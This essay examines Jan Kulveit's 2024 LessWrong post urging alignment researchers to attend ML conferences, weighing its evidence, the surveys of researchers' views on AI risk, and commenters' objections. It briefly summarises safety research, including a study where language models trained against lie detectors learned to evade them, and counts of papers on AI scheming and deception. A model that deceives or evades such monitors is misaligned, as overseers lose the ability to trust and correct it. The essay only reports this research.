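# Jan Kulveit's case that alignment researchers should attend machine learning conferences

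## The post and the two research communities it addresses

Jan Kulveit posted the short essay *You should go to ML conferences* on 24 July 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much work on the risks of AI appears without formal peer review. The essay is for anyone interested in AI, AI safety or "cognition in general", especially those who follow these subjects on LessWrong and its companion site, the Alignment Forum. Kulveit advises them to also attend one of the large annual conferences of machine learning (ML) researchers to find research, and names NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

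Machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data, and it produced today's language models. Alignment research asks how to make AI systems pursue what people want. A good deal of it developed on the two linked websites rather than at machine learning conferences, even though alignment seems to be part of machine learning. The people who read and write mainly on those sites (the alignment community, from here on) have their own vocabulary and their own way of deciding what deserves attention.

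Kulveit belongs to that community and also works at a university. Kulveit took a doctorate in physics at Charles University in Prague and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), according to *Jan Kulveit*, a biography from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. ACS is part of Charles University, whose *Natural and artificial intelligence* describes the group's subject as complex systems that involve both human and artificial intelligence. ACS publishes "academically legible" papers, as ACS Research's *ACS is hiring* put it in October 2025, although papers are not its main aim. Its staff also travel to conferences.

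Two months before the post, in an interview with Filan (2024), *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit had already complained about researchers who do not read work in neighbouring fields, in that case alignment writers on the forums. Kulveit said that much of what they had come up with about language models as predictors repeated ideas from active inference under new names. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input.

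### How research circulates on the forums

LessWrong opened in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason well. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. According to LessWrong's FAQ, his writing attracted readers who cared about both reasoning and AI safety. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a narrower venue for researchers, which it still runs.

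The Alignment Forum team considered the academic model and decided against it. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they write that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a forum has immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality". They explain the last phrase as "peer review", with the quotation marks in the original. They welcome any thought a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab.

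An established LessWrong user can publish a post with one click. A member of the site's team reads a new user's first post before it goes live, as LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, and sometimes rejects it. The Alignment Forum is stricter. In 2021, only about 50 to 100 members could post there directly. Everyone else could submit a piece and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision, or publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it to the Forum. Anything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too.

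Readers then vote. LessWrong asks them to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this" and a downvote as the reverse. A vote counts for more if the user's own posts and comments have earned many points, which the site calls karma, and anyone can add weight to a vote by casting it as a strong vote. The front page sorts posts by score and age, so a well-liked post stays visible longer. Moderators also pick about three posts a week and email them to a list that had passed 30,000 subscribers by January 2025. Readers raise objections in the comments, where later readers can find them together with the author's answers. A reader commented on Kulveit's post to report a dead link to one of the recommended papers, and Kulveit fixed it.

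All this is fast and takes an author almost no effort. But nobody has the job of reading a given post closely, so a careful technical piece on an unfashionable question may get no scrutiny at all. A post's score reflects what readers want more of, which is related to whether the work is right but isn't the same thing. Riedel and MacKinlay (2026) make roughly this complaint in *An Alignment Journal*. They write that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of academic venues but generally sacrifice "quality certification and institutional legitimacy", and that trends and hype can pull attention to the wrong places. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are founding a peer-reviewed journal to fill it, but the voting rules support their complaint.

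### How research circulates at a conference

Machine learning conferences fill the role that journals fill in most other sciences. ICML 2024, which was under way in Vienna when Kulveit posted, is an example.

According to ICML's published calendar, authors had to submit a full paper by 1 February. They received reviews on 20 March and could reply until 28 March. Reviewers and the senior researchers above them kept discussing the paper into April, and authors learned the decision on 1 May. The main sessions ran from 23 to 25 July, nearly six months after the deadline.

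Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The main text of a paper was limited to eight pages, and ICML required "novel results of significant interest to the machine learning community", theoretical or empirical. The 7,474 reviewers and the chairs accepted 27.5% of submissions, or more than 2,600 papers, to the main track, according to ICML (2024). Of these, 144 papers, about one in eighteen, were presented as talks.

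Nearly everyone else presented a poster, a large printed summary of the paper pinned up in an exhibition hall. Hundreds of presenters stand next to their posters for about an hour and a half while visitors walk the rows and ask questions. *Towards Resource-friendly, Extensible and Stable Incomplete Multi-view Clustering*, by Yu, Dong and colleagues, was at number 1308 from 11:30 to 13:00 on 23 July. It is about grouping data when parts of it are missing. Visitors who come for AI safety will pass many papers like this one.

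Workshops are smaller, quicker specialised meetings attached to the conference. They usually last a day and have their own organisers and a lighter review. ICML 2024 held 30 of them on its last two days, and they notified authors by 17 June, less than six weeks before the presentations. ICML also let authors submit the same work to the main conference as long as the workshop had not formally published it. Workshops therefore suit unfinished research, and they come closer than the main track to the pace of a forum. Unofficial workshops, which the conference does not select, run nearby in the same week.

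Most of the delay also matters less because of preprints, which are papers that researchers put online, usually on the server arXiv, before peer review or without it. ICML allowed preprints during review, though it strongly discouraged authors from advertising them on social media. So anyone watching arXiv could have read many of the July papers in the winter. Kulveit concedes that some of the main results are old news by the time of the conference, so the case for going has to rest on something other than hearing results first.

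Conferences also favor certain kinds of work. Riedel and MacKinlay report that the conference cycle serves conceptual and theoretical alignment research poorly, partly because the right reviewers are missing and partly because it is harder to get a paper accepted if it doesn't improve a score on an accepted benchmark. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, but it had 75 papers, compared with the 2,600 in the main track. A forum reader who goes to a conference will find plenty of experiments and much less of the open-ended argument common on LessWrong.

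The meetings have changed since Kulveit wrote, in ways that affect the advice. ICML 2024 drew 9,095 people, including those who attended online. By the opening of the 2026 meeting in Seoul, ICML (2026) counted 20,456 in person, with 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions, and 44 workshops. Weeks beforehand, ICML had warned that registration was very close to capacity, so a visitor can no longer decide late. In 2024, at least one author of every accepted paper had to attend in person, unless something like a visa problem prevented it. ICML now lets authors publish in the proceedings without attending or presenting, so a visitor may find that a paper has no author there to question.

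NeurIPS, by contrast, is meeting at three sites in 2026 for the first time: Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, with workshops between 11 and 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). People who travel to one site will miss those at the other two.

### The argument

Kulveit calls the main point "kind of obvious" and makes it in six numbered parts. Four of them give reasons:

1. Much safety and alignment work is now mainstream machine learning, and the conferences are where it appears. Kulveit cites the best-paper awards at ICML 2024 and adds a personal guess at how much relevant work a forum reader misses.
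2. Poster sessions are an efficient way to screen general ML research, if the visitor prunes by title and abstract first and then questions the authors.
3. ML researchers who have never read the forums serve as a control group. When they take up a question that the alignment community has already worked on, their answers show where people get to without its influence.
4. The opinions of ML researchers about AI risk matter because the public takes these researchers for experts on it. Kulveit thinks the public is wrong about that, and that technical ML training by itself gives no special insight into the risk, but wants alignment researchers to know what the field believes all the same.

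The fifth part lists five papers that Kulveit found at conferences and had not seen anyone discuss on LessWrong. The sixth concludes, more mildly than the title, that going to a conference is "likely worth your time" for people who follow these topics on the community's own platforms.

Not all of these reasons require attending in person. A list of accepted papers is enough to find the safety work and to see which forum ideas outsiders have reached independently. Kulveit acknowledges this, telling people who stay at home that they can still skim the titles, select abstracts and discover new things. But they can't ask an author about a hidden assumption, or learn over a few days of conversation what people in the field really think about AI risk. The case for attending in person therefore rests mainly on the poster sessions and the conversations around them, and it is weaker for anyone who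 doubts that those are a good use of time.

Two proposals follow. Kulveit wants more work to cross between the communities, with some LessWrong posts rewritten as conference papers and relevant ML research summarised for forum readers. And ACS "would probably be happy" to pay for tickets and travel if the attendee writes such summaries in return, on topics that interest the group. (Writing short, readable accounts of other people's research goes by the name of distillation on the forums.)

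Kulveit wants the boundaries of the community to be more permeable, but never uses the word "insularity" and does not tell anyone to give up the forums. Kulveit judges the signal-to-noise ratio of conference papers to be "even worse than on LessWrong", and claims only that a reader can learn more from them in total. Kulveit does not say that attendees need a paper of their own, and Arthur Conmy, who doubts other parts of the advice, says in the comments on the post that people can attend without one. Whether alignment researchers should publish at these conferences is a separate question, which the post touches on only when it proposes converting some forum posts into papers.

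By December 2025 the post had 112 points and 13 comments. Votes carry different weights, so the number of people who voted was probably well below 112. LessWrong's annual review picks out about fifty posts that have lasted well, and the forecast on the page put this post's chance of selection at 9%. The post doesn't have the omega symbol that LessWrong puts on posts shared with the Alignment Forum, so it seems to have appeared only on LessWrong, the more general of the two sites.

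Of the 13 comments, one is an automatic notice, two deal with the dead link and three concern a single paper that Kulveit recommends. The other seven discuss his argument. In one, a commenter asks what an award-winning paper on Kulveit's list has to do with alignment. The other six are about whether an experienced researcher should spend hours looking at posters when they could instead meet friends at the conference and find papers on Twitter.

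## How much safety research and concern about AI risk a visitor finds

Kulveit's first reason for going is that parts of AI safety are "now completely mainstream" in machine learning. The post backs this up with four papers that won best-paper awards at ICML 2024:

- Carlini and colleagues worked out how to copy part of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary queries. For under $20 they extracted an entire layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. One of the authors is Arthur Conmy, who comments on Kulveit's post.
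- Stephen Zhao and colleagues treated several tasks, including the search for a model's harmful outputs, as a single statistical problem. Their method estimates how a half-written text is likely to turn out and spends computing power on the most promising ones.
- Khan and colleagues tested debate, in which two language models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76%, against 60% and 48% for simple baselines.
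- Bruce and colleagues trained Genie on unlabelled internet videos. It turns a text description, photograph or sketch into a virtual world that a user can act in.

Kulveit writes that these four papers make up "about one-third (!)" of the awards, which is slightly too low. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists ten Best Papers, so the four are 40% of them. Including the Test of Time award, which went to an older paper on image recognition, lowers the share to 36%.

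Genie's relevance to safety is doubtful. A LessWrong user called neverix asked in the comments how it was relevant to alignment, and nobody answered. The Genie paper expresses hope that the work will help train general-purpose agents, and people who worry about such agents may want to know how close they are. But on that reasoning almost any advance in AI would be relevant to safety. Without Genie, three of the ten papers count as relevant, which is still about a third.

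The total also depends on how broadly a reader defines safety. Two of the other winners were position papers, one about privacy when models train on data scraped from the web and one about what dataset builders mean by "diversity". Including those brings the total to six. A reader who wants only research on keeping very capable systems under control might count just the debate paper.

Awards also vary a lot from year to year. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) name two Outstanding Papers, both about diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. Neither is about safety, but one of the five honourable mentions clearly is. Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models against lie detectors that read the models' internal activity, and studied when the models became honest and when they learned to evade the detector. The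 award for position papers went to Ball and Hackemann, who argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The programme chairs ensured that the candidates for Outstanding Paper covered all eight of the conference's subject areas and considered topic diversity again when drawing up the shortlist, so the resulting selection is weak evidence of how common any one topic is.

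### What visitors reported

Kulveit guesses that conferences have "maybe 2-3x as much" work relevant to prosaic AI safety (safety research on systems built with today's methods) as someone would get from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other safety channels. The guess is only about quantity, and Kulveit doesn't count the work in either place. A count would be awkward because a forum reader may already have seen a conference paper as a linked preprint.

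Thomas Kwa, who presented an alignment paper at the same ICML, was less impressed with the quality. In notes posted on the Alignment Forum, Kwa reported "tons of papers mentioning safety/alignment" in the main conference but thought that few were good, because alignment had become a buzzword. Many of the papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, came from outside the rationalist and effective altruist circles that overlap with the alignment community. Kwa thought these papers were no more advanced than work done inside those circles in 2022.

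Kwa thought the mechanistic interpretability workshop often had better papers than the main conference. It was so full that people couldn't get into the room during talks. Kwa missed a lot of it and still had posters to read before forming a view of the work there. Kwa found another workshop, on the next generation of AI safety, "kind of a mishmash" and mostly unrelated to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). But it had interesting work on unlearning, which means getting a model to forget something it has learned. Kwa also saw a lot of progress on debate, in experiments and in theory.

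One reader objected to the remark about 2022. The reader thought sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret, had advanced interpretability enormously in the past year. ICML, the reader said, "just rejected a bunch of the good submissions". Kwa agreed that the field had advanced but said the complaint was about the papers ICML accepted. The reader then called peer review in interpretability "generally garbage", though reasonable enough at the workshop.

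If they are right, a forum reader gains less from the main conference than you would expect from Kulveit's multiple, because many of the extra papers aren't worth the time. But Kwa's standard is how far insiders had already got, and outsiders working on a somewhat different problem would do badly by it. In practice, it makes sense for a visitor to leave time for the workshops.

A visitor to NeurIPS 2025 found even less safety research in the main programme. This visitor had just joined Timaeus, a research group that works on a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, and guessed that half a dozen posters, or 0.1% of the total, were specifically about safety. The workshops and side events were much livelier. The visitor had not planned ahead and warned that it was basically impossible to report accurately on a conference with 29,000 people.

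### Counting the papers

On most definitions of safety, half a dozen is far too low. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Silva's main question was whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, which it almost never does, but the count is useful here too. It includes papers with a central aim of aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems:

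| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A second language model's decisions matched the first's 98% of the time on which papers to keep for closer reading, and 85% of the time on the harder question of whether safety was a central aim of a paper.

Kulveit was right that safety had entered mainstream machine learning, and much more safety work has appeared there since. The post's claim that safety concerns are part of the motivation for "hundreds of papers" also looks reasonable. The 2–3x figure is harder to check without a matching count of forum posts. Silva's total more than doubled in the year after the post, so the multiple has probably grown unless the forums grew just as fast.

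NeurIPS had 5,286 main-track papers in 2025. If its share of safety papers was about average, more than 300 were on safety, over fifty times the visitor's figure. The gap may be partly because the visitor looked under the heading of social applications. Of Silva's safety papers, 35% are on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 18% on alignment training. Many posters on these topics probably hung under other headings, and some visitors wouldn't consider them safety research.

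A visitor would find very little on the subjects closest to AI catastrophe. Among 69,290 papers from six years, Silva found 28 whose main subject was one of these: 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to) and one on biological risks. Each paper is counted under only one main subject, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model could count as interpretability, and the number of papers that touch on these questions must be higher. In 2024 Kwa attributed the lack of research on goal-directed agents to a lack of agents to study, and expected good enough agents within one to three years. Companies now sell such agents, but this research was still rare in the main tracks up to 2025.

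Forum readers who like theory may be disappointed too. Agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of alignment research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight, but the number of other safety papers grew much faster.

Other researchers have defined safety research differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Those safety-only papers made up 2.8% of the papers searched, close to the 3.1% Silva found over the same six years, even though Roytburg and Miller's data don't include NeurIPS or ICML for 2025.

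But the two counts mostly cover different papers. Roytburg and Miller include robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs), while Silva puts most of that under reliability. Silva compared the two classifications and found that only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller called safety were safety by Silva's rules. Of the rest, 31% were reliability and 32% were general machine learning, as shares of all the papers Roytburg and Miller called safety. The two classifications mostly agreed on ethics papers.

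How fast safety research appears to be growing also depends on how it is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to count 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025. That is 23% more than in 2024, whereas Silva's count rose by 121%. Stanford HAI also tracks "responsible AI", a wider category that adds privacy, fairness and transparency. It accounted for about 8% of papers at each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025, a share that has been flat since 2019.

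Silva's definition is probably the most useful for Kulveit's readers, because it excludes ordinary reliability work and includes interpretability. It still does not cover the workshops, where both Kwa and the NeurIPS visitor found more of what they wanted.

### What ML researchers think about the risk

Kulveit thinks alignment researchers should learn what ML researchers believe about AI risk, whether or not those beliefs are right. He considers technical training in ML hardly better preparation for the subject than a background in "mountaineering methodology or theoretical evolutionary biology".

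This goes too far, because some disagreements about AI risk depend on technical facts, such as whether training a model against a lie detector makes it honest or only better at hiding its lies. Taufeeque and colleagues studied that question, and an ML researcher can judge their evidence much better than a mountaineer can. But Kulveit has a point about disagreements over how companies and governments will behave. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues think that AI researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses about its future, but may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

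An October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or three other leading venues gives Kulveit's case some support. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of about seventy years suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view on the subject.

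Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, for comparison with its own audience at Harvard. But 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones. A visitor can expect to meet plenty of people who take the risk seriously, but far fewer who think disaster is the most likely outcome.

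These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey was repeated in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts from late 2025. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts were not a sample of conference authors, so their answers can't show whether people at NeurIPS or ICML have become more worried since 2023.

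Leo Gao, who also commented on Kulveit's post, describes in *My hobby* an argument among friends about how much of a bubble they lived in. Gao claimed that even at NeurIPS, half the people wouldn't know what AGI is (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do the full range of things people can). At NeurIPS 2024, Gao stopped people at random in the conference hall and asked them what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew, and at least one of the others guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

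Some LessWrong readers didn't believe Gao's result. One pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind had talked about AGI for years while publishing heavily at NeurIPS, and suspected that some people knew the term but dismissed it as hype. Others wondered whether non-native English speakers used a different term, or whether people said no just to hear what Gao would say next. Gao replied that those who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive, and that researchers from other countries generally use the English technical terms. Gao didn't count two people who said yes but walked off without explaining what the letters stood for.

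Gao's answers are reasonable, but the sample was only 38 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about half to three quarters. Gao later repeated the experiment with 115 people at NeurIPS 2025. Even a precise figure would only measure how many people know an abbreviation. Someone who doesn't know it probably hasn't read much of the alignment community's writing, but could still be worried about AI.

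At ICLR 2025 Gao asked people for their probability of doom, the usual shorthand for the chance that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction. Twenty-one people answered, with a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%, not far from the 16.2% and 5% in the 2023 survey. One person answering 90% instead of 10% would have moved Gao's mean by almost four points, so the difference between the two surveys means little. Gao collected the data with a companion, and noticed that people responded more or less enthusiastically depending on who the companion was.

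Kulveit fully realised only after going to NeurIPS how many people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, were torn about its recent success. They were excited that AI systems were becoming intelligent, but hated that this was largely due to scaling, which means building bigger models with more data and computing power, and that a company like OpenAI was in the lead. Kulveit doesn't say how many conversations this impression came from, and it is more about researchers' feelings towards their own field than about risk. A question about the probability of doom would not reveal these feelings, but they could still affect how researchers respond to warnings. Someone who resents OpenAI's lead, for example, may be quicker to dismiss what the company says about how powerful AI will become.

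## Whether poster sessions repay a researcher's time

Most papers at an ML conference aren't about safety, and Kulveit thinks that some of those are worth finding too. But a single poster session can have 600 papers in it. Kulveit gets through them in three steps:

1. Read all the titles. This usually removes nine out of ten and leaves about 60 papers.
2. Read those 60 abstracts and keep the papers that seem relevant and that you hadn't noticed before. This cuts the list by another factor of three to five, to between 12 and 20.
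3. Go to those posters and talk to the authors.

In a 90-minute session, that allows five to seven minutes per poster, including the walk. Kulveit puts the total at two hours at most, which leaves about half an hour for reading titles and abstracts. To finish in that time, a visitor would have to spend about one second on each title and 20 seconds on each abstract. Newcomers will be slower and should probably do the reading the night before.

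Kulveit gives three reasons for talking to authors at poster sessions. Sometimes a hidden assumption makes a result more or less irrelevant, and asking about it can settle the matter in "tens of seconds". Kulveit also finds that authors are more honest and hedge less at posters, because posters don't go through peer review. Finally, authors usually know more than they put in the paper, including what failed and what people in the area are excited about.

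The last reason seems the strongest, because someone at home has no easy way to find out what failed. The second may help or hurt, since an author with no reviewer to satisfy can also oversell a result. The delay before a conference matters less here, because Kulveit uses the routine to find useful papers that never got much attention.

### Five papers Kulveit found at conferences

Kulveit doesn't say how many sessions it took to find the five examples in the post.

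The first is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting the next item in a sequence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. No computer can do this exactly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks to approximate it by predicting the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks did better, and for transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) the training helped a little on other tasks. The researchers couldn't guarantee that the networks had learned anything as general as the ideal method.

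*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared transformers with newborn chicks. In an earlier experiment, chicks had spent a week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen turning through 60 degrees. They could then recognise it from 11 new ranges of angles. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an animal moving through it would see, and trained transformers on the images. The transformers recognised the object about as well as the chicks did.

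This is a good paper to ask about hidden assumptions. To get answers from the transformers, the researchers added a small classifier and trained it on labelled images of the two objects. In the main test, those images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, help the chicks never had. The abstract doesn't mention the classifier, though the paper explains it fully. The transformers also matched the chicks when the classifier saw only one range of angles, and did better than chance with no labels.

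The third paper is about how far a prompt can change what a model does. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proved that the right prefix can make a trained transformer approximate any continuous function, even if the transformer has just one attention head (large models have many). *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) has since shown that one layer with random, untrained weights is enough for a broad class of smooth functions. But these prompts consist of numbers that may not correspond to any words, so neither result means that a user could get any behaviour by typing.

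A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer hides in a model's output so that people can later tell where it came from. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without much loss of quality. Their attack worked on every existing text and image scheme they tried.

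*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) connects IPO and Nash-MD, two ways of training a model on people's preferences. IPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons between answers. If the model instead keeps producing new pairs of answers, and a second model trained to predict preferences picks the better one in each pair, IPO has the same solution as Nash-MD. That solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other way of answering would beat it more than half the time.

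Some LessWrong readers already knew at least one of the five papers, *Learning Universal Predictors*. The commenter rotatingpaguro had come across it on the site but didn't remember where, and another commenter, Cole Wyeth, was building a project on it. The paper isn't obscure now either, since *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter critical of the method, includes it among the recent work that has made the subject more visible again.

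All five papers were online by March 2024, at least four months before Kulveit's post, but a reader at home would have had to pick them out from thousands of others.

### Objections from experienced researchers

In the highest-scoring comment on the post, Leo Gao writes that "a huge proportion of the value" of conferences comes from meeting new people, catching up with those who live elsewhere, and discussing research. Gao has occasionally found a paper at conferences, but considers this a smaller part of the value. Gao also thinks that published language model research is generally behind what the labs have internally, and that a huge fraction of conference papers won't replicate, study overly simplified problems, or never become useful.

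Published papers may lag behind the labs' unpublished work, but this matters less to people outside the labs. They can't read that work, so a paper may still be the best thing available to them.

Arthur Conmy thinks that reading up on papers and going to poster sessions is "pretty valuable for new researchers", and wishes he had done so before having any papers of his own. But he now expects it would be a waste of his time, because most papers aren't good and it takes him time to work out which ones are. He thinks posters may have some value for conceptual research, but is very sceptical for most empirical work.

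Kulveit replied that it sounds high-status to tell young researchers to visit posters while you just meet your friends, so more people probably say this than should. He added that many people in AI spend hours every week following the news on Twitter, and he really doubts that this is a better use of their time than a poster session. He agreed that wandering between the rows of posters is almost useless.

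The status argument doesn't rebut Conmy's point. It gives a reason to discount a view's popularity, but Conmy argued from the time it takes to judge a paper. His argument could be correct even if making it also makes a researcher look important.

The comparison with Twitter is a better argument, and Conmy accepted it. But it only shows that poster sessions are a better use of time than Twitter. Gao would rather spend the time with people, and Kulveit doesn't compare poster sessions with doing that or with spending an hour on one's own research.

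Conmy then clarified that he does visit posters, but to talk to researchers whose work he already knows, and that he had thought Kulveit was recommending the same for random papers. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, pointed out that Kulveit presumably meant only papers that had passed the title and abstract filters.

Those filters help, but they select for relevance, not quality. They also remove papers the visitor has already noticed, which are the ones Conmy likes to ask about. So Kulveit and Conmy still disagree about unfamiliar papers, mainly about how quickly a visitor can spot a bad one in conversation. Kulveit thinks it often takes less than a minute. An experienced researcher could test this in a single session by writing down an opinion of each paper at the poster and checking it against the full text later.

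The commenter brambleboy defended Twitter, saying that people with good taste share interesting papers there, and that authors usually answer questions and explain their work in threads that are often more useful than the papers. Brambleboy added that preprints make Twitter faster. Twitter provides much of what Kulveit wants from authors, although they may be less willing to discuss failures in public. It works less well for papers that nobody shares, which are the ones Kulveit goes to conferences to find.

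### What attendees go on to cite

*Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on whether seeing research in person makes a difference when everyone can read it online. It uses data from Confer, an app in which people at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020 marked the talks they wanted to see, and examines which papers these people later cited.

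People mark papers that interest them, so citing those papers more than others would prove little about the effect of seeing the talks. The researchers used schedule clashes instead. Suppose Ana marks three talks. The first, at 10:00, clashes with nothing. The other two are both at 10:15 in different rooms, so she has to miss one. If seeing talks leads to citations, Ana should be more likely to cite the first paper than either of the others.

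The first paper could also be better, so the analysis controls for how often people cite each paper overall and how much each person cites. This is possible because another attendee, Ben, may have marked one of the 10:15 talks without marking another talk in that slot. The chance of a citation is a baseline plus τ/(n + 1), where n is the number of other marked talks in the same slot and τ is the effect of being free to see the talk. For Ana, the added term is τ for the first paper and τ/2 for each of the other two.

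Within two years, people had cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked but couldn't see, and 3.9% of the marked papers they were free to see, an increase of 1.5 percentage points, or 62.5%. They may also have seen unmarked papers in the same sessions because they were already in the room. The share of those papers they cited rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, which accounted for 30.5% of all the extra citations.

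Smaller figures from an earlier version of the analysis also circulate. *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2023) reported that attendees cited papers about 50% more often when they had no scheduling clash, and that 22% of the effect came from papers they had not marked. It covered 2,404 people, compared with 2,481 in the later version.

The increase is large in relative terms, but it amounts to about one extra citation per 67 marked papers. If posters worked as well as talks, Kulveit's routine would take three to six sessions to produce one extra citation. The true effect of watching a talk is probably larger, because the researchers knew who was free to attend but not who attended.

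Citations also don't measure some of what Kulveit wants from a poster. A visitor who learns in thirty seconds that a result depends on a bad assumption saves an afternoon of reading, but won't cite the paper.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to ML posters. Most of the data comes from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers, where talks lasted about 15 minutes. Attendees ended up citing papers they hadn't marked, probably because it is awkward to walk out between talks, whereas people can leave a poster at any time. Still, attendees' choices missed many papers that turned out to be useful to them, so a visitor following Kulveit's routine might stop at a few posters that aren't on the list.

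The effect came mostly from papers close to what the attendee had already published. For the more distant half of papers, it was too small to be statistically reliable. Conceptual posts about alignment are far from most ML research, so someone who writes them may get less out of attending than an ML researcher would.

One result also gives a little support to Conmy's view that newcomers benefit most. When the researchers looked only at talks that clashed with at least one other, the effect on marked papers rose to 4.3 percentage points. They suggest that this group has more young scholars, who mark more talks and may be more affected by them, but they didn't test this.

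### Meeting people

Two other studies, about the people one meets at conferences, support Gao. In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, could follow the people who would have been there. Using a similar conference that took place as a comparison, they found that the cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme. The drop was in collaborations between people at different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet.

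In the second study, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly divided about 400 researchers at Harvard and its hospitals among separate rooms for 90 minutes. Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, though the chance was small either way (0.28% versus 0.16%). The result was only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis.

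But the researchers in those rooms were holding a poster session. Half stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. So the experiment supports Kulveit as well as Gao, since these people met by looking at posters. This matters most for newcomers who know nobody at the conference. They may not have an invitation to dinner, but they can walk up to any poster and start a conversation.

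Gao has since become harsher about the official programme. A later post called NeurIPS "mostly a summoning ritual" that brings ML researchers to the same city at the same time. Gao wrote that almost nobody goes to the talks, and even people in the hall are often looking at their laptops. Most of the posters are uninteresting, and the few good ones are often so crowded that it is very hard to ask the authors anything. In Gao's view, the best parts are increasingly elsewhere, at unofficial workshops and at lunches, dinners and parties given by AI companies, investors and groups of friends. There are enough of these events to fill the whole week without ever entering the conference.

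The crowds are a problem for anyone who wants to see the most popular work, but less so for Kulveit's routine, because a paper that few people have noticed is unlikely to have a queue.

### How the routine copes with larger conferences

NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010. In 2025, about 24,500 people went to its San Diego site alone, and the conference had 5,290 posters, according to NeurIPS (2025). A researcher following Kulveit's routine would read about 529 abstracts and visit between 106 and 176 posters. At six minutes each, the visits would take between 10 and 18 hours.

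ICML has grown even faster. Its main track had more than 2,600 papers in 2024, which would have meant roughly 52 to 87 poster visits. The 6,552 papers accepted in 2026 would mean 131 to 218. Few people can have that many useful conversations in a few days, so a visitor now has to be much more selective than Kulveit was, or skip some sessions.

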